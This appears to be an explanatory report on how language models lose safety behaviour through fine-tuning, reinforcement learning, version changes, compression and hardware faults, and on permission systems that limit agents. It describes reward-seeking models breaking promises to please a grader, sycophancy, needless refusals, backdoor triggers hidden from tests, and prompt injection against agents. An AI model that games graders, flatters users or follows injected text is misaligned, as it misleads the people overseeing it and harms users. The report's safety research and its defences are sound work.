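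Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why narrow training damages alignment much more on some questions than on others. A model's activations on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for both pretrained models and models that had already learned to follow instructions, so the pattern seems to come partly from pretraining. The training also shifted activations in overlapping ways on training and test prompts, as one would expect if a few shared directions carry the change. Different learning schedules didn't help much, and the researchers found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

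Betley and colleagues built their dataset so that every answer was flawed. A company that fine-tunes on its own code would have a much lower share of bad examples, so these rates probably overstate the risk of weakening safety training by accident.

### Preference data that favours compliance

Preference training is designed to keep the model close to its earlier version, but it can also weaken refusals if the comparisons favour harmful answers. In Dolci, the public preference dataset that made a model less resistant to jailbreaks, Bhalla and colleagues found cases where the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. They found these cases before training by identifying features of the model's activations that were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Across the whole dataset, the changes they predicted in features of the answers closely matched the changes after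 training, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit).

All four models tested, two Llama and two Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion weights, refused fewer harmful requests after training on Dolci's comparisons than just before. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was probably a general shift towards compliance. A developer who tracked only refusals of harmless requests would have counted the change as an improvement.

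Of the repairs they compared, the most consistent was reward shaping, which replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λs

where s is a score for the unwanted behaviour, read from the model's activations, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards a wanted behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Suppose the comparisons give a compliant answer an advantage of β over a refusal. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of compliance by e, or about 2.7. Filtering out those comparisons would at best leave the odds where they were. A shaping term worth 3β in favour of refusal would multiply them by exp(−2), or about 0.14, and make the model safer than it was before.

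The experimental results roughly matched this. Filtering could keep a model from learning bad behavior. Shaping could also strengthen refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase in needless refusals. The models kept much of the accuracy they had gained. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit in these experiments, so the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

Shaping depends on a clean signal for the target behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to correct four narrower habits learned from Dolci, including flattery in answers about physics. The best method for each habit reduced it on average, but only the drop in made-up links was statistically reliable.

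### Continued reinforcement learning

Developers now give models a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade, such as writing code that has to pass tests. With this training, fading refusals are a smaller concern than the model learning to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't detect it while the grader rewards what the developer wants.

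To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite information about its grader. One copy was trained on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. To validate the method, they had first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

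They applied it to saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage, the rates were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise were thus about 68 times higher with the task-completion documents late in the run, and about 2 times higher at the earlier stage. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader on neutral matters of programming style, while its preferences between other parties changed much less.

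The 87% was close to the late model's rate without any documents, so the training hadn't removed an existing habit of honesty. The 9% is more worrying. A model can look honest because it expects honesty to be rewarded, and a safety test that resembles training would then overstate how safe the model is elsewhere. Training against the bad behaviour may not help much either, if the model mainly learns which situations reward honesty.

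The released o3 had safety training, so these rates don't apply to it. It's also unclear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or a different kind. Other companies' models do show signs of attention to graders. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

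Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for predicting which traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

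A simplified calculation shows how training in more environments can favour general strategies over specialised ones. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of its weight, and training gives up to 100 rewards. With one environment, a specialised strategy and a general one can both gain 10. With ten environments, each specialised strategy gains only 1, because it works in only one of them, while the general strategy can still gain 10. If the general strategy started at 1/403 of the weight of a specialised one, it would end up about 20 times as heavy with ten environments, but would stay at 1/403 with one. Real strategies don't earn equal rewards everywhere, so the calculation illustrates the pressure towards general strategies but doesn't predict a rate.

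Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour beyond its training examples, provided the grader rewards it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 separate tests, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training, and it did significantly worse on 3. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked.

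### Repairs for accidental erosion

The simplest repair is to add examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, so that training again covers harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 500 safety examples added to the Alpaca dataset, the harmfulness rate after training was 19.7%, down from 31.8% without them but still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, so adding more of the same kind didn't help. The researchers suggest that imitating refusals may not match the RLHF that produced the original safeguard.

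The study that found refusals depended on an answer's first few words also proposed a fine-tuning loss that strongly penalises changes to the probabilities of those first tokens and leaves later ones freer to change. In its tests on small models, this preserved most refusals while the models still learned their new tasks. The approach suits the email assistant because its house style mostly affects what comes after the opening. It wouldn't obviously prevent emergent misalignment, which can occur even when refusals survive. *RefusalGuard* proposes protecting the refusal directions, and other researchers have used a KL penalty to keep the effects of narrow training from spreading.

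A developer can also fine-tune first and restore the refusals afterwards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to refusals, and that this explains both why safety is fragile and why it can be recovered. If the model still represents a request as harmful, retraining only has to reconnect that signal to a refusal, which could take little training. But the repair is another round of training, and its loss doesn't cover the email style or resistance to injection unless the developer adds examples of those too.

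Whichever of these methods they use, developers still have to test the model after the last change to its weights, and the tests have to cover more than refusals.

### Repairs against deliberate removal

An attacker can work around each of these repairs. Against simple attacks, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten reduced the rate for the obedience attack from 87.3% to 13.0%. But Qi and colleagues also used both harmful and safety examples to train a model with a hidden trigger. It gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests and to 63.3% of those containing the trigger. The safety examples helped hide the damage from tests that lack the trigger, so a provider can't rely on a standard set of questions to find out what a customer has trained into a model. *Safety Offset Learning* notes that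 attackers have also got past defences that protect only an answer's first tokens.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can choose the loss function, add its own safety data, run its own tests and close a customer's account. An attacker can download an open-weight model and train it without any of these safeguards, so any resistance to that training must already be in the weights.

Researchers have tried to build in resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues describe early work that trained small models to be harder to fine-tune for harmful tasks. They also suggest selecting pretraining data more strictly, but they expected neither method to completely prevent the removal of safety training. More recently, Jagadeesh and colleagues took their model trained on beneficial traits and a version from before reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice.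 The table shows how far each model's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | With beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The bad advice spread much less to other subjects in the model with beneficial traits. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish that the traits caused the difference, because the other model had no reinforcement learning, and any large amount of it might entrench behaviour in the same way. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main benefits on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including resistance to harmful persona prompts, but got much weaker results on other models.

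The harmful fine-tuning targeted health, so the health scores are the relevant ones for someone who wants to remove a safeguard. The extra training made little difference to them. HealthBench scores fell by 0.31 with it and by 0.35 without it. The extra training limited the side effects of harmful fine-tuning much more than the intended effect, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep training it.

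## Version changes, compression and hardware faults

A company can lose safeguards when its vendor replaces the model, even if the company does no training itself. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Companies that run a model on their own machines may also compress it to save memory, and faulty hardware can alter the stored weights.

### Prompts and filters made for the old model

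New model versions often refuse different requests than earlier ones did. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. A security firm that upgraded would probably notice the mistaken refusals first, because its own staff would run into them.

After a model update, action filters keep the thresholds that someone chose by observing the old model. Suppose the old email assistant requested ten deletions a day and the new one requests forty because it tidies up without being asked. A filter with the same error rates will then raise about four times as many false alarms on deletions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

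Vendors also change filters without changing the weights. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Fable 5's users got far fewer biology blocks in August 2026, although work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. A company that tested the product in July had therefore tested a different system under the same name.

Prompts written for an older model cause subtler problems. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to review any system prompt or harness they carry over from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The problems it lists include agents asking for unnecessary approvals or holding back routine work. Some of its fixes involve deleting lines from the system prompt, or from the notes and rules that an agent carries between tasks. An instruction added to correct a careless model can make a more careful one overcautious,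 and users who are asked to approve everything learn to do so out of habit.

Developers can set an effort level to control how much the model thinks, but the amount of thinking at a given level, such as "medium", varies between versions. Anthropic recommends testing the levels again when changing versions. Developers may also be unable to apply corrected instructions to old conversations, because Fable 5.2's interface can reject a stored conversation if the developer has edited its system prompt.

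Other instructions left over from earlier models affect oversight more directly. Some of those models gave too many progress reports, so developers told them to hold all findings for the final response. Fable 5.1 already reports less, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises removing such instructions. If they remain, a user might learn that the assistant misread the task only after it has sent the emails. Instructions to explain the model's reasoning in its answers can trigger one of Fable 5's filters, and Opus 4.8 may then answer instead.

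Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This supports the claim that newer models need fewer instructions to write good code. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Anthropic had written some of its early guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and coding evaluations may not detect a rare deletion.

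### Did Fable 5.1 get worse?

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 compares four models on two tests of misuse, which Anthropic ran without its extra safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters. The computer-use test contains 112 harmful tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance. The coding test contains 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, each run ten times.

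| Model | Harmful computer-use tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | 93.8% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 96.9% |

A company upgrading from Mythos 5 would see almost no difference. One upgrading from Opus 5 would see computer-use refusals fall by eight points and coding refusals rise by almost seven, so the change can't be described simply as safer or less safe.

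It's also unclear how much of the eight-point gap is real. If two models refuse shares p₁ and p₂ of n tasks, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is roughly

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With rates of 85.7% and 93.8% on 112 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points. The 8.1-point gap is about two standard errors, which is at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 0.2 to 15.9 points.

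Anthropic also averaged the scores differently. The figure for Opus 5 combines runs with and without thinking, while the Mythos models always ran with thinking. Opus 5 could have refused anywhere from 87.5% to 100% of the tasks with thinking on and still averaged 93.75%, so the gap between the models with thinking on could be anywhere from 1.8 to 14.3 points.

Results for individual tasks would help, because both models were given the same ones. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 16 tasks and Opus 5 failed to refuse about seven. If those seven were all among the 16, the models differed on nine tasks, all of which Opus 5 refused, and chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 0.4% of the time. If none of the failures overlapped, the models differed on 23 tasks, of which Opus 5 refused 16, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

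Smaller regressions would usually go unnoticed. If the true refusal rate fell from 94% to 92%, a comparison on 112 tasks would find a statistically significant drop less than 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a tester would need around 2,500 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if the models were compared task by task.

The coding result is no more certain. Mythos 5.1's lead is about 3.5 standard errors if all 610 malicious runs are treated as independent. But each request was run ten times, and runs of the same request tend to come out alike. If they always did, the lead would be only 1.1 standard errors.

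Larger tests can reveal small changes. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 95.7% of risky requests about disordered eating, compared with 97.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic called the two comparable, but Fable 5.1's failure rate was about twice as high (4.3% compared with 2.1%), and the reported margins of error are narrow enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. In the Claude app, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 99.4% and Fable 5 scored 99.6%.

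Anthropic had earlier addressed most of Mythos 5's regressions in conversations about self-harm by updating the app's system prompt, and left changes to training for future releases. Developers who connect to the model directly use the same weights without that prompt.

In Anthropic's simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. For an email assistant, this may matter more than any of the scores above. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

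### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented regression in a commercial product occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

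The formula for RLHF's ideal solution shows how this can happen. In an invented example, a candid answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the main signal favours the candid one by 2β. The ideal model is then candid 88% of the time. If two changes each favour flattery by 1.2β, either one alone lowers that figure to 69%, but both together lower it to 40%. Testing changes separately can therefore miss their combined effect.

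OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but sycophancy can also affect users with no bad intent. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it rewarded much the same behaviour as the training had. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

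The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

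OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy test mainly helps to catch sycophancy. Experienced testers had given the better warning in this case because they could notice problems that nobody had decided to measure.

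### Routing between versions

Some products use several models at once. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, the software can route it to Opus 4.8, and in one set of tests Anthropic routed blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Users then meet a mixture of versions. If the filter diverts a share f of requests, the product's failure rate is

(1 − f) · a + f · b

where a is the new model's failure rate on the requests it keeps and b is the older model's rate on the requests it receives.

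In a coding test with the weaker of Gray Swan's two automated attackers, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the answered requests sent to Fable 5.1. Injections succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, for an overall rate of about 9.3%. The filter never diverted requests from Sonnet 5, a smaller model, and injections against it succeeded 0.3% of the time with thinking on. In this test, a developer who chose Fable 5.1 because it was the stronger model would have been less protected than one who chose Sonnet 5.

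Routing does less harm when the filter rarely triggers or the older model resists attacks well. On Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, the filters diverted 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and the attack success rates were almost identical for the two models, at 0.06% and 0.07%. The filters diverted about half of the coding runs but under 10% of the runs with ordinary tools. An email assistant would probably stay on the new model most of the time, while an agent that works on security code might almost never use it.

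Some of this is reasonable to accept because the older model gives less help to an actual attacker, which is the filter's purpose. But scores for the new model alone don't measure the whole product, so an operator should record which model answered each request and report each model's results separately.

### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes about 3.5 and fits on many home computers. The usual method replaces each weight w with

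s · round(w / s)

where s is a step size shared by a group of weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and no weight within the range moves by more than 0.05. Each error is small, but billions of them occur at once, and a model's tendency to refuse depends on how they add up.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a compressed model that still writes well also still refuses harmful requests. It covered six open models in up to eight compressed versions each. Six of the formats are from the GGUF family, which is popular on personal computers, and the other two are the 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ. The third column shows how many versions lost no more than two points in quality score while their refusals fell by at least ten points.

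| Format | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell | Largest change in refusals, judged by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

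Moderate compression in the GGUF formats did little harm, although one 4-bit version failed the study's wider safety checks. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ. Its refusals fell by 68 points on the study's direct measure while its quality score rose by 8.5, so checking the quality score alone would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

Compression shouldn't make a model write better, so that rise is suspicious. The study measured changes against the uncompressed model where one was available and otherwise against the least compressed version. The formats also run on different software, so some of the drop might come from the software, for example from how it formats prompts. That possibility makes the table weaker evidence against AWQ and GPTQ as methods, though it wouldn't reassure a company that deploys the same combination of format and software.

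Other research is also mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. It also cites a 2024 finding by Hong et al. that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. The largest models Kadadekar tested had about 7 billion weights, so larger commercial models may respond differently.

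The damage is hard to predict from a model's internal activations. In every AWQ and GPTQ version that Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction in the activations was nearly the same as before compression, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 would be identical), yet many of those versions refused far less. The versions that lost the most refusals also tended to lose their stock opening phrases, which fits the earlier finding that refusals depend heavily on an answer's first few words. Kadadekar used changes in those openings to build a quick screening score. It flagged all ten problem versions, including one borderline case, and cleared about two-thirds of the rest, but he had calibrated it on the same models.

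*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests why the effects are so irregular. The researchers moved blocks of weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Most of the refusal behaviour transferred with the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Much less transferred with the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. But adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. If the blocks interact like this, we can't work out the effect of rounding all of them by adding up the effects of rounding each one.

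Attackers can also exploit compression. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that quantisation can activate harmful behaviour that the full-precision model suppresses. A company that downloads a model, tests it at 16 bits and deploys it at 4 bits would miss this behaviour in testing. Methods such as *Q-resafe* (2025) are meant to patch a model's safety after compression, but the patched model has new weights and needs testing too.

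### Flipped bits

A memory fault can flip a stored 0 to a 1, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which is harmless. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives a number greater than 10³⁸, which will probably turn the model's output into nonsense that somebody would notice quickly. With 4-bit weights, one flip can move a weight by at most half its range, but a flip in the step size shared by a group of weights affects the whole group.

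In the worrying case between these extremes, the model still writes normally but refuses less. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists hardware faults and random noise in the weights among the changes that may be enough to weaken safety training, and cites experiments in which deliberately injected faults did so. Such experiments show that the failure is possible, but they don't measure how often stray errors cause it. Stray errors should rarely do so. A 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits contains 112 billion bits, and if 1,000 of them were critical for refusals, a random flip would hit one about once in 112 million times. These odds don't apply to an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

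Servers commonly use error-correcting memory, which typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. The check bits allow it to correct any single flipped bit in each group and detect any two. It can't correct a file that was already damaged when the server loaded it, and it doesn't cover mistakes the processor makes while calculating.

An integrity check detects changes to the file of weights. When testing finishes, the operator computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of all the weights. The software compares it with the deployed copy's fingerprint at each start. Changing even one bit gives a different fingerprint. If the two don't match, the remedy is to load a clean copy. A match proves only that these are the weights the operator tested, so the check doesn't help against a bad update. Customers of a hosted model usually can't compute the fingerprint, so they have to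 rely on the vendor and on watching the model's behaviour.

### What to test again

The tests an operator needs to repeat depend on what changed.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Refusals, needless refusals, injection, use of memory, and the filters' errors on the new model's actions |
| New prompt or effort setting | The assistant's ordinary tasks, plus any behaviour that a deleted instruction used to prevent |
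| New filter or threshold | Missed attacks, false alarms, and the share of requests that go to another model |
| Further training | Everything on the list for a new version, including unrelated subjects |
| Compression | Refusals and injection in the compressed model, on the software that will run it |
| Suspected hardware fault | The fingerprint of the weights, then a short set of fixed prompts |

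Testers need to check the settings as well as the scores. Some of Gray Swan's runs were mislabelled as tests of Claude models without thinking because a default had changed. Newer versions used thinking unless the tester switched it off, so an old test script ran them with thinking on.

Operators should run the old and new versions on the same tasks and read the cases where the outcomes differ. Even if nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference, so operators should use fresh tasks to repeat any test that shows one. Releasing the new version to a few users first and keeping the old one available also helps. OpenAI could undo its update in about a day because it still had the previous model.

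## Permissions and data rules enforced outside the model

Operators have to retest a model's refusals and its resistance to injection after every update, because both exist only in the weights. Rules enforced by ordinary software keep working in the conditions that weaken these trained safeguards. If a mail program rejects every message to an address outside the contact list, it does so whichever model made the request and whatever that model had read. Security engineers have relied on such rules for half a century, and researchers have recently adapted them to agents. But many harmful actions break no rule, and the strictest systems stop agents from finishing a large share of ordinary tasks.

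### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. A program with few permissions can do little damage, whether it fails because of a mistake or an attack. Lin and colleagues cite the paper as the basis for SafeHarness's tool controls, which sort tools into five levels of risk and issue tokens that expire after a set time or number of uses. For example, an email assistant could get a token to delete drafts in the invoices folder during one task, and would need a new one the next day.

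Permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Security engineers call a trustworthy enforcer a reference monitor. Every action must pass through it, the program it controls must not be able to alter it, and it should be small enough for people to check thoroughly. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has a similar design. One process handles data from the network and a separate monitor process holds the privileges, so an attacker who takes over the network process doesn't gain them.

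Rules can be enforced outside an agent's model because the model can only request actions. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) runs the model in one process and the tools and checks in another. It treats the model as fully untrusted because an attacker may already control it through prompt injection, poisoned memory or any other means. Fokou therefore tested the checks without a model, by sending them harmful tool calls directly. The default settings blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, letting about three through, and the strictest settings blocked all 280.

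Fokou, an independent researcher, was testing his own system. Its default settings also use classifiers and a language model for calls that fixed rules don't settle, so the 98.9% figure doesn't measure fixed rules alone. The test method is still good because its result doesn't depend on how easily an attacker can mislead a particular model, so it stays valid when the model changes.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model, because it doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker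 could use every tool the model can call, and put more effort into fixed limits on actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't delete the user's drafts, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from forwarding an invoice after reading it.

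### Planning without reading the emails

One way around this problem is to split the work between two models, so that the one choosing actions never reads untrusted text. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed it further in CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). In CaMeL, one model writes a plan as a program from the trusted request alone. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the developer's rules.

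For the invoice task, the program would search the inbox, have the second model pick out the invoice, forward it to the accountant and delete the old drafts. A stranger's email can supply data to this program but can't add a step. Hong and colleagues describe this as separating control flow (which steps run) from data flow (the information that passes between them).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time and attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben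 and Cara may read a summary of both.

Developers can then enforce two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

The email assistant would handle the invoice task as follows.

1. The planning model reads the user's request, which counts as trusted, and calls the inbox search.
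2. The search finds four emails. The software labels the dates as trusted and the subjects and bodies as untrusted. It stores each untrusted field in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks the second model which of the four emails contains this month's invoice. The software forces the answer to be a number from 1 to 4.
4. The planning model reads the number and requests to forward that email to the accountant, whose address comes from the user's contact list. The software fills in the email's text only after the planning model has made the request, and then applies the rules.
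5. The planning model requests to delete the old drafts, which it can identify by their dates.

If one of the emails contains an injected instruction, the second model might follow it and answer 3 instead of 2. The accountant would then get the wrong email, but the instruction couldn't add a recipient or delete anything else. The number is still untrusted data, so a strict version of the first rule would stop the task at step 4. FIDES lets developers make an exception for answers that carry very little information, and a choice among four emails carries only two bits. But the information adds up across exceptions, and ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 different plans.

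The second rule causes more problems. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The accountant is neither, so the rule would block what the user asked for. A developer can instead enforce only the first rule and treat a trusted request to forward something as the user's permission to share it. This makes the assistant usable but removes a protection against mistakes, because the planning model could misread the request and share the wrong file.

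### What FIDES guarantees and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the attack that had worked best against that model. With the rules switched off, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the planning model in FIDES could still choose to open the untrusted variables. No injections succeeded against either agent when the rules were on.

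Using a fixed set of attacks is less of a weakness here than it would be in a test of a detector, because the rules apply to labels, which an attack's wording doesn't affect. The labels are the weaker part of the evidence, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer with a real product has no list of attacks to work from and could easily overlook a field, such as the name of an attachment.

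The count of zero also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers discounted all three after reading the transcripts. Across the systems they tested, the discounted cases included attacks that the software had blocked, messages that the rules allowed, and attacks that changed the agent's text but not its actions. Changing only the text could still harm a user who relies on a summary.

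The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent, with GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same rules. But its average was only 50%, compared with 84% for an agent without rules. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which is hard to accept for GPT-4o. They report a loss of only 6.3 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model, but they measured it with the rules off, so it reflects how much harder the variables make the work and excludes the tasks that the rules block.

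Better models complete more tasks under the rules. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at using the variables. Both models date from 2024, so the models of 2026 probably lose fewer tasks to the rules. Some loss will remain with any model, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. The right actions depended on what the agent read in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. An email assistant may therefore lose less than average.

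The ordinary agent's lead in task completion is also smaller under attack. Without rules, it completed an average of 72% of its tasks, while FIDES with rules stayed at about 50%.

FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to a place where an attacker could read it. The agent's choice of actions can still reveal something about that data. Suppose the agent reads a confidential email about a contract and then sends the supplier a standard thank-you note only if the manager has signed. The note contains nothing secret, but the supplier can infer from its arrival that the manager has signed. To prevent this completely, the software would have to forbid nearly all outside communication after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

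The guarantee doesn't make the agent's decisions sensible either. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent never opened them, judged one payment suspicious because it was large, and changed the password. The agent broke no rule and the benchmark counted this as a success, but a careful person would have checked the descriptions.

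### The Rule of Two

Developers can get some of the same protection without labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

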